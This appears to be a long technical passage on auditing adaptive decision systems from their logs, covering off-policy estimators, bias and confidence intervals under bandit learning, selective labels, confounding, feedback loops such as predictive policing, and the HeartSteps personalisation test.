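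| Estimator | No faults | Model ignores activity | Wrong probabilities | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.456 | 0.456 |
| Outcome model | 0.30 | 0.456 | 0.30 | 0.456 |
| Doubly robust | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.456 |

The doubly robust estimator is the safest choice here, but it fails as badly as the outcome model when both parts are wrong. Bottou and colleagues point out that it can also reduce the random error, because the weights multiply only what the model failed to predict. With the correct model, the standard error in the example falls from 0.027 to 0.025. The gain is small because all the evidence about prompting inactive users comes from the same 50 prompts.

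Self-normalising is a common default, but it can overcorrect. Suppose that by chance the app had prompted 60 inactive users instead of 50, and six of them had gone for a walk. Plain weighting then gives 0.31. The weights now add up to 1,100, so the self-normalised estimate is 310/1,100 = 0.282, which is further from the true 0.30. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, study an alternative that subtracts a constant β from every outcome before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

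V = β + (1/n) Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − β)

Jeunen and Gupta prove that in large logs, self-normalising is equivalent to setting β to the alternative rule's true value. The best β is the covariance of w and wr divided by the variance of w, which usually differs from that value. In the example, the true value is 0.30, but the best β is about 0.11, and using it on the lopsided log gives 0.299. The auditor has to estimate β from the log, which introduces a small bias unless they use one part of the data to estimate β and another to estimate the rule's value. Jeunen and Gupta still regard self-normalising as a convenient default for very small logs.

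None of these estimators can, on its own, handle actions that never appear in the log, hidden causes that make an outcome model wrong, or the bias that arises when the logging rule was learning. The next section covers all three problems.

### Why long sequences are hard

The calculations above treat each decision separately. A rule that runs for a week changes a whole series of decisions, and the probability of a series is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The weight for one person's week is therefore also a product:

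W = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T

Suppose an app makes five decisions a day, each time sending a prompt with probability 0.5, and the auditor wants to evaluate a rule that always sends one. A day on which the app sent all five prompts gets a weight of 2⁵ = 32, and every other day gets 0. On average only one day in 32 counts, so 1,000 days of data provide about 31 usable days. If the auditor weighted whole weeks of 35 decisions instead, only about one week in 34 billion would count.

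Modest changes to the decision rule cause the same problem, but it builds up more slowly. A rule that prompts with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5 gives a weight of 1.2 to each prompt and 0.8 to each silence. The squares of these weights average 1.04, so the effective sample size is roughly the number of series divided by 1.04 to the power of T, the number of decisions in each series. A thousand person-weeks have an effective sample size of about 250. A 90-day trial with 450 decisions per person would need about 46 million participants to reach an effective sample size of one.

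One way to avoid multiplying weights across the whole series is to ask a narrower question. If the auditor changes only one decision and leaves the rest to the logged rule, there is only one weight. Another way is to assume that a short list of current facts, called the state, captures everything in the past that matters. The auditor can then fit a model that predicts a person's total future outcomes from the current state and action.

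*Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (2025) applies this approach to a trial of health notifications with four decision points a day. At each point, the app sent nothing with probability 0.75, an activity notification with probability 0.125, or a diet notification with probability 0.125. The alternative rule would have sent activity notifications more often when a person had recently been inactive and hadn't received many of them. Its estimated long-run value was 90.86, compared with 91.09 for the original rule, so the estimates provide no evidence that the change would have helped. They equal the rules' true values only if the model of future outcomes is right, which is a much stronger requirement than correct action probabilities.

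### The Bing experiments

Bottou and colleagues applied weighting to a continuous setting called the reserve, which is the minimum score an advertisement needs to appear above Bing's search results instead of at the side. For each page, they multiplied the reserves by a random number with an average of 1. About 95 per cent of these multipliers lay between 0.52 and 1.74. They collected data on 22 million pages over five weeks.

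To estimate the effect of reserves that were, say, 18 per cent lower, they imagined drawing the multipliers from the same kind of distribution with an average of 0.82. Each page's weight is the density of its multiplier under the new distribution divided by the density under the old one. A page with a multiplier of 0.7 gets a weight of about 1.6, and one with 1.5 gets about 0.3. They could therefore use the same log to estimate the effects of many different reserves, including ones that vary with the search query.

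Very large weights would make such estimates unstable, so the team dropped the pages with the most extreme ones. They then reported two kinds of uncertainty. The outer interval reflects the limited number of pages, and it shrinks as more data arrive. The inner interval reflects what the dropped part might have contained. If W is the average of the weights after dropping, and outcomes lie between 0 and M, then

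clipped estimate ≤ true value ≤ clipped estimate + M(1 − W),

apart from sampling error. In the 1,000-decision example, dropping all weights above 5 removes the inactive users. The clipped estimate is 0.25 and W is 0.5, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The two intervals call for different remedies: a wide outer interval means that the operator should collect more of the same data, while a wide inner one means that the system has to try a greater variety of actions.

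Bottou and colleagues checked their estimates on a separate group of pages, of equal size, where the reserves were actually about 18 per cent lower. Advertisements per page, clicks per page and revenue all closely matched the estimates. This is good evidence that the estimates are reliable for a change well inside the range that the random multipliers covered. Outside that range, the inner intervals widened sharply. The experiment also randomised by page, not by person, so it couldn't show how users would react to months of seeing more advertisements.

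Compared with another group of pages that had no randomisation, the pages with random multipliers had slightly more advertisements above the results, but no significant difference in clicks or revenue.

The team later got narrower intervals from the same data by basing the weights on what users saw. Many different multipliers lead to the same advertisements on a page, and users can't respond to a score they never see. The researchers therefore compared the probability of each page's set of advertisements under the new and old reserves, instead of the probability of its multiplier. This noticeably extended the range of reserves for which they could estimate clicks accurately. Revenue estimates needed a further adjustment because the price of a click also depends on the scores.

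### How often the estimates agree with live tests

Four companies published comparisons in 2025 and 2026. Their estimates were generally good for predicting whether a change would help, but poor for choosing between nearly equal candidates.

At Netflix, a small share of traffic goes to a system that picks images and video previews at random with known probabilities. In *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) consider these exact probabilities the most important ingredient in estimates that track live results. They used inverse-probability weighting to estimate that two new models for choosing previews would improve on the old one by 0.332 and 0.380 per cent. A five-week live test found gains in streaming of 0.187 and 0.193 per cent. The estimates correctly predicted that both models would help. They also ranked the two correctly,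 but this could easily be luck because the live results differ by only 0.006 percentage points.

The results for artwork were less clear. Kong and colleagues tested one version that analysed the images, another that shared one model across five screen formats, and a third that did both. For the version with only the shared model, weighting predicted gains of 2.2 per cent on one format and 1.7 per cent on another, but the live result was flat. The combined version had the best estimates and was the only one with a significant live gain, of 0.127 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the estimates were for individual formats, while the live test measured all of them together.

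The other three companies worked without exact probabilities from a random log. In the advertising auctions of the South Korean company NAVER, the advertisement with the highest score always wins. Plain weighting then counts only the cases where the old and new rules agree, so it can never show that the new rule is better. To avoid this problem, *Breaking Determinism* (Yeom, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) models how the scores of competing advertisements vary and uses this to approximate each one's probability of winning. When checked against a two-week live test, the method had correctly predicted the direction of changes in click rate 92 per cent of the time. That is impressive for a log with no deliberate randomness, though the accuracy of the probabilities depends on how well the competition is modelled.

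Meta's advertising system also lacks usable action probabilities, because several later stages can change what the ranking rule chose. Malmir and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to estimate the probability that each rule had produced a pairing of user and advertisement. The weight is the ratio of two such probabilities, so if the classifier gives a candidate rule 0.6 and the current rule 0.2, the weight is 3. They ran the current rule and five candidates live on separate shares of traffic, then tried to identify the best candidate from each of 50 random samples of the data. Inverse-probability weighting succeeded 24 per cent of the time and the best doubly robust version 44 per cent, compared with 20 per cent expected from random guessing.

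The estimated click rates were fairly close despite these low figures. The average error was about 4 per cent for weighting and 2 per cent for the doubly robust estimators, compared with 12 to 14 per cent for the outcome models. But the candidates were almost tied. The candidate ranked first by the main outcome model led the runner-up by an average of only 0.15 per cent, and the two swapped places in 24 of the 50 samples. Malmir and colleagues conclude that only a live test could separate them. In a simulation where the candidates' values were typically 5 percentage points apart, the same doubly robust method identified the best one in 90 per cent of trials even when overlap was poor, compared with 60 per cent for weighting.

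Airbnb's researchers found estimates from old logs too inaccurate for choosing which search rankings to test live. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise that uses live traffic. For each search, the system calculates both the old and the new ranking but shows only one. If the user books a property, the researchers check how high the other ranking placed it. In 30 cases, the results had a correlation of 0.65 with those of later full-scale live tests, accounting for about 42 per cent of the variation. An auditor who has only historical records and controls neither ranking should expect a weaker match.

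All of these studies treat the live test's result as correct, but live tests have random errors too. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, 2026) shows that a live test can rank the wrong algorithm first more often than an offline evaluation does. In a live test, different people try each algorithm, and one group may happen to be keener than the other. Offline estimates for two algorithms come from the same log, so an unusually keen set of users raises both estimates and has less effect on the difference. An auditor comparing two rules should therefore evaluate both on the same decisions and calculate a confidence interval for the difference, because two separate intervals can overlap widely even when the log contains clear evidence that one rule is better.

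## Correcting for the system's own past choices

A learning system determines what evidence it collects. It may drop an option after a few bad results, refuse loans to applicants who seem likely to default, or send patrols back to streets where earlier patrols recorded crime. These choices distort the log in different ways, and importance weights correct only some of these distortions.

### Averages that run too low

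Suppose an option succeeds half the time. The system tries it once, and tries it again only if the first attempt succeeded.

| History | Probability | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, no second try | 1/2 | 0 |
| Success, then failure | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Success, then success | 1/4 | 1 |

The expected success rate is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5. A failure on the first try ends the data collection, so no later result can correct the low average, while a success leads to another try that tends to pull the average back down. If the system kept trying until its first failure, the expected rate would be even lower, about 0.31.

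The same thing happens in longer logs. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of two equally good options. A fair coin assigns the first half of the cases, and then the option with the better average so far gets 90 per cent of the rest. Each option's final average is too low in expectation. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the shortfall is about 0.0085 after 1,000 decisions, which is small compared with the random error.

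This bias can be slow to disappear, however. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) studies UCB1, a standard learning rule that always takes the option with the highest score. An option's score is its average so far plus a bonus of √(2 log t / n), where t is the number of decisions and n is the number of times the system has tried that option. For two equally good options, the paper's formula puts the average shortfall at about 0.13 standard errors after 1,000 decisions and 0.10 after a million. When one option is clearly best, its bias is negligible, but the formula gives each worse option a shortfall about twice as large as in a tie, at 0.27 standard errors after 1,000 decisions and 0.19 after a million.

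To test for this bias, an auditor can check whether an option's action probability changed with its earlier outcomes. If it did, the auditor can run the restored learner many times on simulated outcomes with a known success rate. The bias is the gap between the average estimate and the known rate.

Pooling data across users sometimes removes this bias. A thousand copies of the two-try system, one for each user, would make about 1,500 tries and record 750 successes. The pooled rate is 0.5, which is correct, even though the average of the thousand individual rates is 0.375. But pooling works only if the option is equally good for everyone, because otherwise the second tries go mostly to the people who respond best. Pooling also doesn't help with a system like Oralytics, which learned from all its users together and so left a single history.

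Inverse-probability weighting also removes the bias, as long as the system always has some chance of trying the option again. If the system makes a second try with probability 0.1 after a failure, those second tries get a weight of 10, and the expected estimate is exactly 0.5. In one history out of 40, though, the estimated success rate is 500 per cent. Weighting makes the estimate vary far more, so the auditor needs a reliable measure of its uncertainty.

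### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. It works when estimates from many repetitions would follow a bell curve whose width the analyst can predict. In a learning system, that width can depend on chance outcomes early on.

Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, give an example with two equally good options. After a short trial period, the system assigns a probability of, say, 0.9 to the option that happened to do better and 0.1 to the other. The variance of an option's weighted outcomes is about 1.1 times that of its raw outcomes if its probability is 0.9, and about 10 times if it is 0.1. The estimates therefore follow a mixture of a narrow bell curve and a wide one, which has heavier tails than a single bell curve.

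Plain averages avoid this problem when the trial period is a tiny part of the log, but not when it is half of it, as in the trial that Hadad and colleagues describe. In that trial, a one-sided test with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent wrongly puts an option's value below its true value about 9.5 per cent of the time if the option lost the first half, and about 1.7 per cent of the time if it won. The errors roughly balance over all histories, but an auditor asking whether the system was right to abandon an option needs the test to be accurate for options that lost.

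The difficulty is greatest when the options are equally good, which is a hypothesis that an auditor will often want to test. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (2020) proves that in this case the action probabilities of a common learning rule don't settle on fixed values, however large the batches of data, and that the usual estimate of the difference between options doesn't follow a bell curve. When one option is better, the problem eventually goes away.

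### Intervals that allow for learning

Hadad and colleagues start with the doubly robust estimator, which averages one score per decision. They replace the plain average with a weighted one:

V = Σ hₜΓₜ / Σ hₜ, where hₜ = √eₜ

Here Γₜ is the score for decision t, and eₜ is the probability that the system gave to the option for that decision. The variance of a score is roughly proportional to 1/eₜ. A score has about twice the variance of the raw outcomes when eₜ is 0.5, and about 50 times when eₜ is 0.02. Multiplying each score by √eₜ makes all the variances equal, so the total no longer depends on which option did well by chance. This second set of weights introduces a small bias, which disappears as the log grows.

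For ordinary data, analysts often split the records at random, fit the outcome model used in the scores on one part and apply it to the other. Lee and Ma (2024), in *Off-policy estimation with adaptively collected data*, point out that this isn't valid when earlier outcomes influenced later actions. In that case, the predictions for each decision must come from a model fitted only to earlier decisions.

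Hadad and colleagues simulated three options with a learning rule that kept each option's probability of being chosen at or above a slowly shrinking minimum. When the options were equal or nearly equal, ordinary confidence intervals around plain averages contained the true value far less often than they should have. The adaptively weighted intervals had roughly the right coverage, even though the worst option sometimes had only about 50 observations in a log of 100,000. *Efficient Inference Without Trading-off Regret in Bandits* (2021) reported a less favourable result from a simulation with two options, in which a test based on adaptive weighting still had a slightly inflated false positive rate.

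Most deployed systems also consider the person's circumstances, so the amount of usable data varies by kind of case. Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*, extended the weights to vary with these circumstances. In simulations built from 86 public datasets, adaptive weighting reduced the error of the doubly robust estimator in most cases and halved it in many. The version with the smallest errors did not always have the best confidence intervals. When all the options were equally good, only the simpler weights, which ignore circumstances, had the right coverage.

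Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference*, divide each score by an estimate of its standard deviation given everything that came before. They estimate it by reweighting the earlier decisions to resemble those of the current rule. In tests on 57 datasets and four alternative rules, with 10,000 decisions per run, the method's intervals had better coverage than those of all five other methods. The test was demanding because, by the end, the system chose at random in only about one decision in 2,000.

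These intervals are valid only if the auditor fixes the end date in advance. An auditor who checks every week and stops when the result looks convincing will too often find effects that aren't real. Anytime-valid intervals solve this problem because, with 95 per cent probability, they contain the true value at every moment from the start. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents such intervals for decision rules that change as they learn. The guarantee holds for logs of any size and doesn't rely on a bell-curve approximation, but the intervals are wider.

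*Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2023) measured the difference. In each of 10,000 simulated trials, a learning rule assigned 800 cases to three equally good options in four batches of 200. A 95 per cent interval should miss the true value 5 per cent of the time.

| Method | Misses, option chosen in advance | Average length | Misses, leading option after three batches |
|---|---|---|---|
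| Each batch standardised separately, then combined | 4.9% | 0.292 | 7.1% |
| Last batch only | 4.8% | 0.690 | 4.9% |
| Last batch plus compatible earlier information | 5.2% | 0.582 | 5.0% |
| Anytime-valid | 0.4% | 0.692 | 0.6% |

The first method, from *Inference for Batched Bandits*, works because the action probabilities stay fixed within a batch. It is the best choice for an option that the auditor named beforehand, since the anytime-valid method would need more than five times as much data to match its precision. But its error rate rises to 7.1 per cent if the auditor first looks for the leading option and then tests it. An auditor should therefore write down which options to test before opening the log, or use one of the other three methods.

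All of these methods evaluate a fixed alternative rule. Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* that intervals are often too narrow when the alternative is itself a learning system. Simulation, which the next section covers, is a better basis for intervals in that case. Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) report in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* that simulation can also make intervals for single options up to 50 per cent narrower.

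### Actions the system never took

Many systems choose without any randomness. At any moment, UCB1 gives one option a probability of 1 and the others a probability of 0. Waudby-Smith and colleagues exclude such rules from their method because inference about the alternative is generally impossible without overlap.

A log from UCB1 still contains outcomes for every option, because the bonus of a neglected option grows until the system tries it again. If success rates stay constant, an auditor can use the plain averages, either corrected with Wang and colleagues' formula or paired with anytime-valid intervals designed for averages. The auditor is much worse off when the system's choice depends on the person. If an app always prompts active users and never inactive ones, no statistical method can estimate from its log how inactive users respond to prompts.

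To test for overlap, the auditor divides the log into groups of similar cases and compares the alternative rule's actions with the logged probabilities in each group. If 300 of the alternative's 1,000 decisions would prompt users whom the system never prompted, the auditor has to assume the outcomes for that 30 per cent. A probability slightly above zero is not much better. Zhan and colleagues describe "drifting overlap", in which a system gradually stops taking an action in cases where the action seems to work badly. In their example, the alternative always takes an action that is best for 60 per cent of cases. As the system learns, it almost stops taking that action in the other 40 per cent, so the few remaining examples get enormous weights.

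Some logs only appear to have overlap. A model might give an action a score of 0.93, while the system takes the highest-scoring action every time. The score measures the model's confidence, and an auditor who treats it as an action probability will get the wrong weights. Auditors can check for this by taking all the entries with a logged probability of about 0.2 and seeing whether the system took the action in about a fifth of them. Analysts sometimes estimate a deterministic rule's probabilities from how often it chose each action in the past, but Hadad and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee valid intervals.

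With an old log, the auditor's best option is usually to evaluate the alternative only on cases with overlap and report what share of all cases they make up. Cut-offs provide a little more evidence. If the app prompts everyone with a score above 0.60, users at 0.59 and 0.61 are nearly alike, so comparing them gives an estimate of a prompt's effect on users near the cut-off. That estimate may be quite wrong for someone with a score of 0.20.

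### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective-labels problem in 2017, in work on bail, where no one can observe whether a defendant kept in jail would have missed a court date.

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 60 of them (10 per cent) default. An alternative rule would approve the same 600 and another 100. If none of the extra borrowers defaulted, the overall rate would be 60/700, or 8.6 per cent, and if they all did, it would be 160/700, or 22.9 per cent. The log alone can't narrow this range. A model trained on the approved applicants can predict a default rate for the others, but the prediction assumes that refused applicants behave like approved ones with the same recorded details. That is doubtful if loan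 officers refused people for reasons they didn't record.

Missing outcomes also keep a learning system from correcting some of its mistakes. If it wrongly approves an applicant who then defaults, it can learn from the default at its next update, but if it wrongly refuses someone, it gets no data on whether they would have repaid and may go on refusing similar people indefinitely. The same problem arises when a system drops an option after one failure and never tries it again.

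An auditor should first count the decisions that could not produce an outcome, separately for each group of applicants, and find out how the database stores them. If it records refused applicants as "no default", every refusal counts as a success and the lender's default rate appears to be 6 per cent.

Differences between human decision-makers can partly make up for the missing outcomes of refused applicants. Suppose two loan officers receive applications at random, and one approves 90 in every 100 while the other approves 70. The auditor takes the first officer's 90 approvals, all with known outcomes, and has the algorithm refuse 20 of them. The auditor then compares the remaining 70 with the second officer's 70. If fewer of the algorithm's 70 defaulted, the algorithm chose better at the same approval rate. The comparison is approximate, because the algorithm might have approved some of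 the ten people the first officer refused, and it is not valid if one officer gets harder cases.

The lender can also approve a few refused applicants at random. If it approved 20 of the 400 and five defaulted, the estimated default rate among refused applicants would be 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 9 to 49 per cent. A sample of 20 is therefore enough to rule out very low or very high default rates, but too small to set a lending policy.

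### Overrides and unlogged inputs

In some systems, staff can overrule the algorithm. A nurse might cancel an exercise prompt because a patient looks unwell, so the patients who receive prompts will have been healthier from the start. If the log doesn't record how patients looked, auditors can't adjust for this difference, and the prompts will seem more effective than they are. This is confounding again. The logged action probability is also wrong, because it describes the algorithm's choice without accounting for the nurse's cancellations.

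One way to test for hidden influences on the system's choices is to check whether a choice appears to affect something that happened before it. A prompt at 5.40 pm cannot change the number of steps someone took at 3 pm. If people who received prompts had already walked more than others with the same logged inputs and action probability, something outside the log influenced who received them. Passing this test makes a hidden influence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

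When the log contains both the algorithm's choice and the final action, the auditor can group people by the algorithm's choice and ignore the overrides. Chance still determines who is in each group. Comparing the groups gives the effect of the algorithm recommending a prompt, which is often what an audit of the algorithm needs.

Without that record, the auditor can calculate sensitivity bounds, which show how far the answer could move if hidden influences had a given strength. Suppose 1,000 people had the same logged inputs. The 500 who received an action succeeded 60 per cent of the time and the other 500 succeeded 50 per cent, an apparent effect of 10 percentage points. The bounds depend on how much the two groups' success rates would have differed if both had received the same treatment.

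| Largest assumed difference between the groups under the same treatment | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| None | +10 points |
| 5 points | +5 to +15 |
| 10 points | 0 to +20 |
| 20 points | −10 to +30 |
| No limit | −45 to +55 |

The last row assumes only that success rates lie between 0 and 100 per cent. For a yes-or-no outcome, the resulting range of possible effects is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so the data cannot show whether an action helped without some assumption about hidden influences.

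A small hidden influence can produce the apparent effect. Suppose the action did nothing and 550 of the 1,000 people were going to succeed anyway. If staff gave the action to 300 of those 550 and 200 of the other 450, the log would look exactly the same. Staff could easily give it to 55 per cent of one group and 44 per cent of the other without noticing the difference.

If the range includes zero, the action could have helped, harmed or done nothing under the stated assumption, so the range is not evidence that the action had no effect. The most useful figure to report is the break-even point, the amount of hidden difference at which the range first reaches zero. Here it is 10 points, or about 4 once the auditor allows for random error in a sample of this size. The auditor can then compare the break-even point with how much the estimate shifts when a logged factor is left out. If leaving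 out age shifts the estimate by 8 points, an unlogged factor of similar importance is quite plausible, and the finding is weak. The finding is fairly secure if no logged factor shifts the estimate by more than 1 point.

### Decisions that change later cases

The methods described so far assume that a system's decisions don't affect which cases it sees later, but some systems' decisions do. For example, two districts might have the same crime rate, but 51 recorded crimes in the first and 49 in the second. Each day, a program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, and the patrol records one more. After 100 days, the totals are 151 and 49. Someone relying on these records would conclude that the first district has about three times as much crime as the second, and each day's patrol would seem to confirm the program's prediction that more crime occurs there.

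Predictive policing is the best-known historical case. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published version of PredPol, a commercial program for predicting where crime would occur, on records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The simulated patrols went mainly to Black and low-income neighbourhoods, although drug use was spread much more evenly across the city, according to estimates based on a health survey. Lum and Isaac could not have found the problem from the police records alone.

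*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) provides newer evidence from a field experiment in which a platform recommended more recent content to one group of users. These users consumed more of it, as expected. So did the control group, whose algorithm hadn't changed, because both algorithms trained on the same pool of data. The experiment assigned whole countries to one group or the other, which made it less likely that users in one group had influenced friends in the other.

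Sharing data in this way can make the worse of two algorithms win a live test. A greedy algorithm always takes the option with the best average so far. On its own, it can get stuck on a poor option, and its losses then grow with every decision. If it shares data with an algorithm that explores, it learns from the other's experiments without taking the losses they cause. Li, Wang and Wang prove that its total losses then stay below a fixed limit, while those of the exploring algorithm keep growing slowly. The greedy algorithm wins the test but would do far worse if the company adopted it for everyone. The test still ranked the two algorithms correctly in the cases they studied where the worse one explored too much.

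One proposed check uses the gradual rollouts companies already carry out. If overall results get worse as the apparent winner receives more of the traffic, the test probably picked the wrong algorithm. An auditor can look for this pattern in records of past rollouts. Giving each algorithm its own data prevents the problem, but each then learns more slowly and the company has to maintain two sets of models.

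An auditor can test for feedback more directly within a single randomised log. In HeartSteps, the auditor can take moments with the same inputs and action probability, then compare the next day's inputs after a prompt with those after silence. Only chance separated the two groups, so a clear difference means that prompts change later cases. In that case, estimates made one decision at a time have a narrower meaning. As Waudby-Smith and colleagues explain, they describe how the alternative would have done at each moment given the history that the actual system created, not how it would have done if it had been used from the start.

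The remedy depends on how the feedback works. If patrols change only what the police record, weighting can correct the counts. Suppose that over 100 days a program sends its patrol to one district with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.1, and records 90 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. Dividing each count by the district's patrol probability gives 100 for both. This method needs some randomness in the patrols, and it fails if patrols also change how much crime takes place. In that case, the operator has to randomise by district, or by person for an app, and keep each assignment for months so that its effects can build up.

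### Deliberate randomisation

Randomising some decisions, with recorded probabilities, supplies the missing overlap, reveals some of the missing outcomes and rules out hidden influences on the randomised choices. It doesn't help with decisions already made, and it gives some people a worse action. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a year and, in a random 5 per cent of them, takes an action whose success rate is 10 percentage points below that of the best action. About 500 people a year then miss a success they would otherwise have had, and the operator can estimate the action's success rate with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Reducing the share to 1 per cent cuts the number of missed successes to about 100 and raises the standard error to about 1.6 points. Missed successes fall in proportion to the amount of randomisation, while precision falls only with its square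 root, so a small amount is usually worthwhile.

The same trade-off applies to the bias in plain averages. For UCB-type rules, Wang and colleagues show that halving the bias requires about four times the losses from exploration.

People may reasonably object that they never agreed to take part in an experiment. Bibaut and colleagues accept that systems that keep exploring must follow the same ethical guidelines as conventional randomised trials. Defenders of randomisation can reply that using an untested rule is also an experiment on the people it affects, but one that nobody can learn from. This reply is persuasive when experts don't know which action is better but much weaker when they do, and it doesn't remove the need to ask for consent.

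A second objection is that a coin toss treats identical people differently. A fixed cut-off has a similar flaw, since it treats applicants who score 599 and 601 differently when the gap may be pure measurement error. Operators can answer much of this objection by randomising only among cases close to the cut-off, where there is little reason to prefer either action. But an auditor then learns nothing about people far from the cut-off, because the data don't cover them.

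Averages may hide harm to a small group, so Bibaut and colleagues recommend analyzing subgroups separately. Probabilities can also vary with risk, as in Waudby-Smith and colleagues' example of a trial where most patients have a one-in-five chance of receiving a new treatment, but those in a small high-risk group have only a one-in-1,000 chance. A patient from that group who receives the treatment gets a weight of 1,000. Their intervals remain usable because the width depends on how much the weighted outcomes actually vary, not on the largest possible weight.

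For some decisions, randomising in both directions would be indefensible. No court should jail a defendant at random to improve its data. One-sided randomisation, in which the operator occasionally grants what the system would have refused but never refuses what it would have granted, is easier to justify. A lender lacks repayment data only on the applicants it refused, so randomising only refusals loses very little information. It can still do harm, because a borrower who defaults may be worse off than one who was refused. The lender can limit the harm by making these loans small and absorbing the losses itself.

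## Testing whether a learned pattern is more than chance

Randomisation makes a log easier to analyse, but it also lets luck affect what the system learns. If the first few prompts happen to come before long walks, the app raises its estimate of how much prompts help that person. The day 30 estimate uses mostly the same data as the day 29 estimate, so the effect of early luck can last for weeks and look like a stable preference.

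Suppose that prompts have no effect, and that each day adds one independent comparison between prompts and silence, equally likely to favour either. In about 43 per cent of cases, the running average will stay on the same side of zero for at least 81 of the first 90 days. An auditor who saw a graph of one such case might easily conclude that the app had learned something about the person.

### Switching off the effect

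Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, developed a test for this problem and applied it to HeartSteps. It has five steps:

1. Choose a score for the pattern, such as the share of days on which the app forecast a benefit from prompts.
2. Fit a model of each person's responses to the log.
3. Set the effect in question to zero in the model and leave everything else as it was.
4. Rerun the whole learner on the simulated person, from its original starting assumptions and with new random draws. Repeat this several hundred times.
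5. Compare the real score with the scores from the reruns.

If many reruns score as high as the real trial, chance alone could explain the pattern. If almost none do, either the effect is real or the model is wrong in some other way.

For HeartSteps, the model of a person's response was

R = g(s)·α + A·f(s)·β + ε

where R is the logarithm of the steps in the next half hour, and A is 1 if the app sent a prompt and 0 if it didn't. The first term gives the steps expected without a prompt, the second gives the effect of a prompt, and ε is whatever the model failed to explain. To switch off all effects of prompts, the team set β to zero. They kept each ε at its original decision time, so that a busy week or a gradual change in someone's habits would also appear in the reruns.

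The person walked 640 steps after Tuesday's prompt. If the prompt's estimated effect in the fitted model is a 49 per cent increase, the no-effect version gives about 430 steps for that half hour, whether or not the rerun sends a prompt (assuming the same dosage). The reruns simulate collecting the data again, but the team kept most inputs, including location and recent step counts, as logged. Only the dosage figure changed with the new prompts.

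### The HeartSteps result

The trial had 91 users, and the analysis covered 90 days for each. In the first week, the app sent prompts with a fixed probability of 0.25 while the algorithm learned from the results. After that, the algorithm set the probabilities.

The score used the app's own forecast, which is the estimated benefit of a prompt minus the expected cost of wearing the person out, divided by the uncertainty of the estimate. A user looked personalised if the forecast was positive on at least 90 per cent of usable days, or on at most 10 per cent. A day was usable if the app could have sent a prompt at two or more decision times and the algorithm had updated the night before. Only 63 users had enough usable days. (One passage of the paper implies that at least 60 per cent of days had to be usable and another implies 25 per cent, so an outside auditor would need the code to reproduce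 the selection.)

Of the 63, 18 looked personalised. The team then ran 500 simulated trials, each with all 63 users and no true effect of prompts.

| Forecast positive on | Users in the real trial | Simulated trials with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of days | 17 | Always fewer |
| At most 10% of days | 1 | Always more |
| Either | 18 | More extreme in about 20% of trials |

A total of 18 is unremarkable, since chance alone produced a more extreme total in a fifth of the simulated trials. But the total combines two very different counts, so a simulated trial with three users at the top and 15 at the bottom also gives 18, although it looks nothing like the real one. The forecast subtracts a penalty for wearing people out, and only that penalty remains when prompts have no benefit. This is probably why consistently negative forecasts are common in the reruns.

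The one-sided counts are more informative than the total. If prompts really helped many of these people, more users should have positive forecasts than chance would produce, and fewer should have negative ones. Both happened, and the two differences largely cancelled out in the total.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the two sides separately to refine their first result, and an auditor should be wary of tests run after a disappointing one. The evidence here is strong enough to overcome this concern. None of 500 simulated trials reached 17, so the probability of a count that high under the no-effect model is very likely below 0.6 per cent, and doubling that limit to account for testing both sides gives 1.2 per cent. The one-sided results also held for nine combinations of cut-offs, while the result for the total depended heavily on which cut-offs were used.

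The team also compared each of the 18 users with 500 reruns of that user. Thirteen had scores that their reruns rarely matched, and the other five did not clearly stand out. One user's forecast was positive on every usable day, which never happened in that user's reruns. If prompts had no effect on anyone, about three of the 63 users would still have a score in the most extreme 5 per cent of their own reruns. The 13 are therefore good evidence that the app personalised its prompts for some people, but a few of those results may be due to chance.

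### Which inputs mattered

An auditor usually wants to know which inputs the system learned to use. The test can address this by switching off one input's influence at a time, so that the effect of a prompt no longer depends on that input but can still depend on the others. Each user's score is the share of usable days on which the average forecast was higher when the input was 1 than when it was 0. A score of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 counts as a pattern.

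| Input | Users analysed | Users with a pattern | Simulated trials without that input's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation: steps at this time of day have varied more than usual over the past week | 60 | 39 | Always fewer |
| Location: away from home and work | 12 | 7 | Always fewer |
| Engagement: opened more app screens than usual the day before | 43 | 4 | Nearly always at least as many |

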